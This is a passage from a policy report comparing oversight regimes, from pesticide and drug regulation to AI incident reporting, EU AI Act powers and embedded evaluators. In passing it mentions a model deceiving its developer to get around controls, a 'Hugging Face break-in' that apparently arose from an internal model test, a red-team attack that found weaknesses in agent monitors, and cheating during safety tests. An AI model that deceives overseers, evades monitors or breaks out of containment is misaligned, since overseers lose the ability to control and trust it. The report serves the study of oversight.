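Insurance also leaves the information asymmetry in place. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that insurers often cannot see which AI systems their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist, so they struggle to distinguish low-risk customers from high-risk ones or to notice when a customer becomes careless after buying cover. That analysis concerns businesses that use AI, but an insurer would have the same difficulty with a developer that kept its incident logs private.

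Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, yet according to CSIS, insurers never built the means to verify their customers' security. They learned to price the risk but did little to reduce it. An AI insurer could require access to a developer's models and logs as a condition of cover, but the developer could switch to a less demanding insurer unless the law set minimum requirements for every policy.

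## Compulsory disclosure, raw data and expertise inside government

A government can make disclosure a legal duty, whereas an insurer can ask for information as a condition of cover. The duty is most effective if it applies before a study begins, because a company that has to announce its studies in advance cannot wait for the results before deciding which ones to mention.

### Announcing studies before they begin

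The European Union has had such a rule since 27 March 2021 for pesticides, food additives and other products that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, a company that commissions a study to support an application must give EFSA the study's title and scope, the name of the laboratory, and the planned start and finish dates. If the laboratory is in the EU, it must separately notify EFSA of the study. When the application arrives, officials can compare it with the notices.

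An application fails if the company leaves out a notified study without a valid reason. The company may reapply with the study included, but officials wait six months before they start checking the new application. A company that submits a study it never announced faces a similar delay. Losing six months of sales on a new product could cost a company more than a modest fine.

EFSA also publishes the studies supporting a valid application, apart from a limited list of trade secrets such as manufacturing methods. Mie and colleagues had to use freedom-of-information law to get the full chlorpyrifos study, but researchers can now download the reports in a new dossier. Before a renewal, the company must announce the new studies it plans, and EFSA invites comments on their design. A toxicologist could object to an unsuitable rat strain before the laboratory doses any animals. The same regulation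 introduced the publicly funded verification studies that the European Commission can request.

These rules should expose a company that finishes a study and then leaves it out because of the result. The company and an EU laboratory would both have to break the law to hide a study from the start. But the rules would not have exposed the nine brain-development studies missing from European dossiers, which all predate the regulation by more than a decade.

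The duty to notify also covers only studies that a company runs to support a European application. Syngenta said that it had designed its missing studies for American requirements. A company could use the same argument to keep a new study out of EFSA's database, though it would still have to include the study in its dossier. Laboratories outside the EU have to notify studies only where an international agreement requires it. Bayer ran tests in Kansas, and Syngenta's laboratory in Cheshire has been outside the EU since Brexit. EFSA may have no laboratory notice to compare with the company's for studies run in such places.

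There is little direct evidence so far of how well companies comply or whether the regulation has changed any conclusions. Most pesticide decisions still rely on studies that began before March 2021.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed ending routine renewals for most pesticide substances. In four of the nine cases that Mie and Rudén found, officials had discovered the missing study themselves during a renewal review. With fewer renewals, officials would have fewer chances to find old omissions, which the notification rule does not cover.

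### How the US drug regulator reanalyses trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets drug companies run their own clinical trials but requires them to hand over the data for each patient in a standard format. FDA statisticians can then repeat a company's analysis or try a different one, and FDA inspectors visit hospitals to compare the data with medical records.

Access to the full trial results protected the FDA from a selective report on the painkiller Celebrex. In 2000 a medical journal published six months of results from a large trial, which suggested that the drug caused fewer serious ulcers than older painkillers. The trial had continued for longer, and over the full period the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The FDA kept the ulcer warning on the label. Doctors who had read only the journal article did not know about the later months.

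A reanalysis can also raise a false alarm. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through patient files from a trial of the diabetes drug Avandia and found heart problems that the manufacturer's analysis had not counted. The FDA restricted the drug and required an independent review of the trial. Duke University researchers paid by the manufacturer reclassified the cases and got results close to the original ones, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. Because the patient files still existed, the two sides could settle much of the argument without a new trial.

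The FDA needs a lot of money and staff for this work. In fiscal year 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data. Company fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs. In early 2025 its drug centre had more than 5,000 staff, although they did much besides reanalysing trials. The American AI testing centre has an annual budget of $10 million, slightly more than two drug application fees.

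No single drug company can cut off this money to punish a reviewer. But the FDA negotiates the fee programme with the industry every five years before Congress renews it, so companies together have some influence over deadlines and priorities. Reanalysis also cannot make up for a trial that was too short or left out the patients most at risk.

An AI regulator could adopt part of this approach by requiring developers to submit full transcripts of their safety tests. The regulator could then decide for itself how to score cheating, a choice that greatly affected METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. It would still need access to the model to run tests that the developer had not.

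### The EU's new powers over AI developers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that the British and American testing institutes lack. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to hand over technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if officials need to investigate a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an API or to its source code.

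The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million for refusing a request or giving misleading answers. A Commission spokesman said in September that officials could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

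The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

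The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security incidents in the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Under a voluntary agreement, officials would have had to accept those documents or ask again without the power to compel an answer.

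Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts much of the research and testing done before release. If the exemption covers internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission's powers may be weakest before release, when outsiders know least.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had apparently announced no Article 92 evaluation and no fine. It has used its power to ask companies questions but, as far as the public knows, has not tested a model to check their answers. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each company that received a request, and a thorough evaluation of a single model can take a team weeks.

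### Incident reports in California and New York

American states have concentrated on making companies report safety incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but the laws differ in how quickly companies must report an incident and in how they protect whistleblowers.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
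| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for employees who manage serious risks, and an anonymous internal channel | General state labour law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

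New York's shorter deadline gives officials a better chance to respond while an incident is still under way. A company may understand little after three days, so its first report will often be incomplete. California's whistleblower rules may be more valuable than a fast deadline, because an employee can report an incident that the company has decided not to report. But the rules protect only employees with responsibility for serious risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on general labour law.

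In both states, the developer first decides whether an event qualifies. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so a company's lawyers could dispute whether a similar event met the definition. Officials would also need a way to check the developer's description, as Cruise's crash report to NHTSA showed.

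The EU has had a similar problem. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which give it sources besides the companies.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

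In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing teams of outside evaluators in AI companies, with continuing access like an employee's. The teams would look for problems themselves, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Anthropic already published risk reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

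*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, made embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation. The others include outside testing and limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. A law would impose on Anthropic's rivals a burden that Anthropic has already accepted, so the company has a commercial interest in it as well as a safety one. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, may pursue AI legislation, but that the White House may resist.

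Two short trials suggest that evaluators can find more when they work inside a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Even in the company's offices, they could not query the model involved or look directly at some of the infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

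Both companies have since gone further. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-level access, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

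Amodei compared the September plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation at the University of Wyoming, objected that bank supervisors can stop a line of business or force out managers, whereas Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, she thought evaluators would look much like an internal compliance department if a company chose them, restricted them and could ignore them. She also acknowledged that bank supervisors had missed major failures and that critics often accused them of being too close to the banks.

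Amodei's November outline partly answers the objection about powers, because it would let the government block risky training. Evaluators could then report their findings to someone with the authority to act. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns to the company's board first, and to government if the company's own oversight fails. That order makes sense for ordinary weaknesses, but an evaluator who found an immediate danger would need to contact officials directly.

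### Pay, tenure, rotation and freedom to publish

Amodei's September definition covers the evaluators' access and duties but not their pay or how long they would serve. Anthropic has said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants to rule out payment that depends on the findings and to rule out any other significant business between the evaluator and the company. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as one of its evaluators is hard to reconcile with that last condition, because the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients.

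An evaluator paid a fixed fee still hopes to have the contract renewed. A common fund could pay the evaluators instead, as a central pool paid the auditors in Gujarat. Fixed terms would also help, if the company could remove an evaluator only for a breach of security or similar misconduct and had to justify the removal to an outside body. Without this protection, a company could accept a critical report and quietly replace the evaluator who wrote it.

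Rotating evaluators limits the friendships that develop when they share an office with company staff for years. The US nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors to a different plant after at most seven years. Seven years would be very long in AI, but frequent moves waste time. An evaluator who needs three months to learn a company's systems would spend a quarter of a one-year posting doing so, but only about 8% of a three-year posting. Staggering three-year terms would keep someone on the team who already knew the systems. Banning evaluators from joining the company for a year or two afterwards would also reduce the temptation to write lenient reports in the hope of a job.

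Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would control the text and tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions. METR had weaker terms for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had a legal right to block some conclusions. Evaluators also need legal protection from retaliation. California's new whistleblower rules would not cover them because the rules apply to a developer's own employees.

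Of these conditions, control over hiring and dismissing evaluators probably matters most. An AI company that picks its own evaluators can meet every other condition and still choose people it expects to be sympathetic.

### Boeing staff who worked for the aviation regulator

More access does little good if officials cannot understand what they receive. Kolt and colleagues list technical competence as a separate requirement for any agency that receives AI companies' reports, alongside secure systems, legal authority and independence. An agency without enough experts may ask the company's staff to do the work instead.

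The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing's own employees to help certify the 737 MAX. American law lets the FAA delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees check designs for the agency, but the company pays them and manages their careers. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 of them.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing's early safety assessment assumed that the software could move the tail's stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software operate at low speeds, but FAA engineers did not receive an updated assessment that fully reflected the change. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019,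 and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. A committee of the House of Representatives found in 2020 that at least four Boeing employees with delegated authority had known about this, and it found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents with delegated authority reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

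Delegation was only one cause of the crashes. Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from the FAA, so an agency that did all the work itself could still have missed the danger. But the FAA had too few people who knew the system well enough to notice that the assessment no longer matched the aircraft. In December 2020, Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve delegated employees individually and prohibiting manufacturers from pressuring them. It kept delegation because the FAA would have needed far more engineers to do the work itself. In September 2025, the FAA again let Boeing issue final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX aircraft, every other week.

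Unlike these Boeing employees, embedded AI evaluators would work for an outside organisation. But the arrangement would be closer to Boeing's if a government accepted the evaluators' conclusions and had nobody who could judge them.

### Hiring experts from the companies

Governments can also recruit experts. Britain's AISI has attracted skilled technical staff although it pays less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what leading AI companies pay. Its senior recruits have included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI's tests of models such as GPT-6 Astra suggest that this recruitment has worked, since the institute designed difficult simulations and published unflattering results.

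The American centre nearly had a director with similar experience. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that while Burns was still completing the hiring process, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. The only reason an official gave was that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

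Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, which makes a political motive plausible, but no public evidence establishes one. The department also did not say that Burns had a conflict of interest. Fall had long experience of managing science but not of building advanced AI models, so the centre had already lost a specialist before Fall left in July.

Officials who come from the industry warrant caution because a former employee may own shares whose value depends on a test result, have friends at the company or hope to return. American law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and ethics rules generally bar them from cases involving a former employer for a year. A director who had left Anthropic could sell any shares and let a deputy handle Anthropic's models while still supervising tests of OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Microsoft's and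 xAI's. This would be awkward when the centre compared models from several companies, but the centre could still use most of the director's expertise.

A long waiting period before people may join an agency would do more harm in AI than in toxicology. EFSA generally applies a two-year cooling-off period to outside experts with recent industry ties, and a toxicologist loses little knowledge in that time. Knowledge of AI models goes out of date much faster, as AISI's network tests showed. Restrictions on moving to industry after leaving an agency are better, because they weaken the hope of a future job without barring skilled people from joining. However, a researcher who cannot return to industry for two years may ask for a higher salary or decline the post.

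The Boeing case gives more reason to worry about assessors whom a company still pays than about those who used to work for one. Boeing employees did delegated government work while the company controlled their promotions, whereas a former employee who has sold their shares no longer answers to the company. A blanket ban on hiring people with industry experience would exclude many of those who understand advanced models best and leave the agency more dependent on the companies' explanations.

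The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests borrowing expertise from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. They would check the classified process for identifying models with dangerous hacking abilities, in which the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The centres would still have to compete with AI companies for staff, and most of their income comes from the government departments whose judgments they would be checking.
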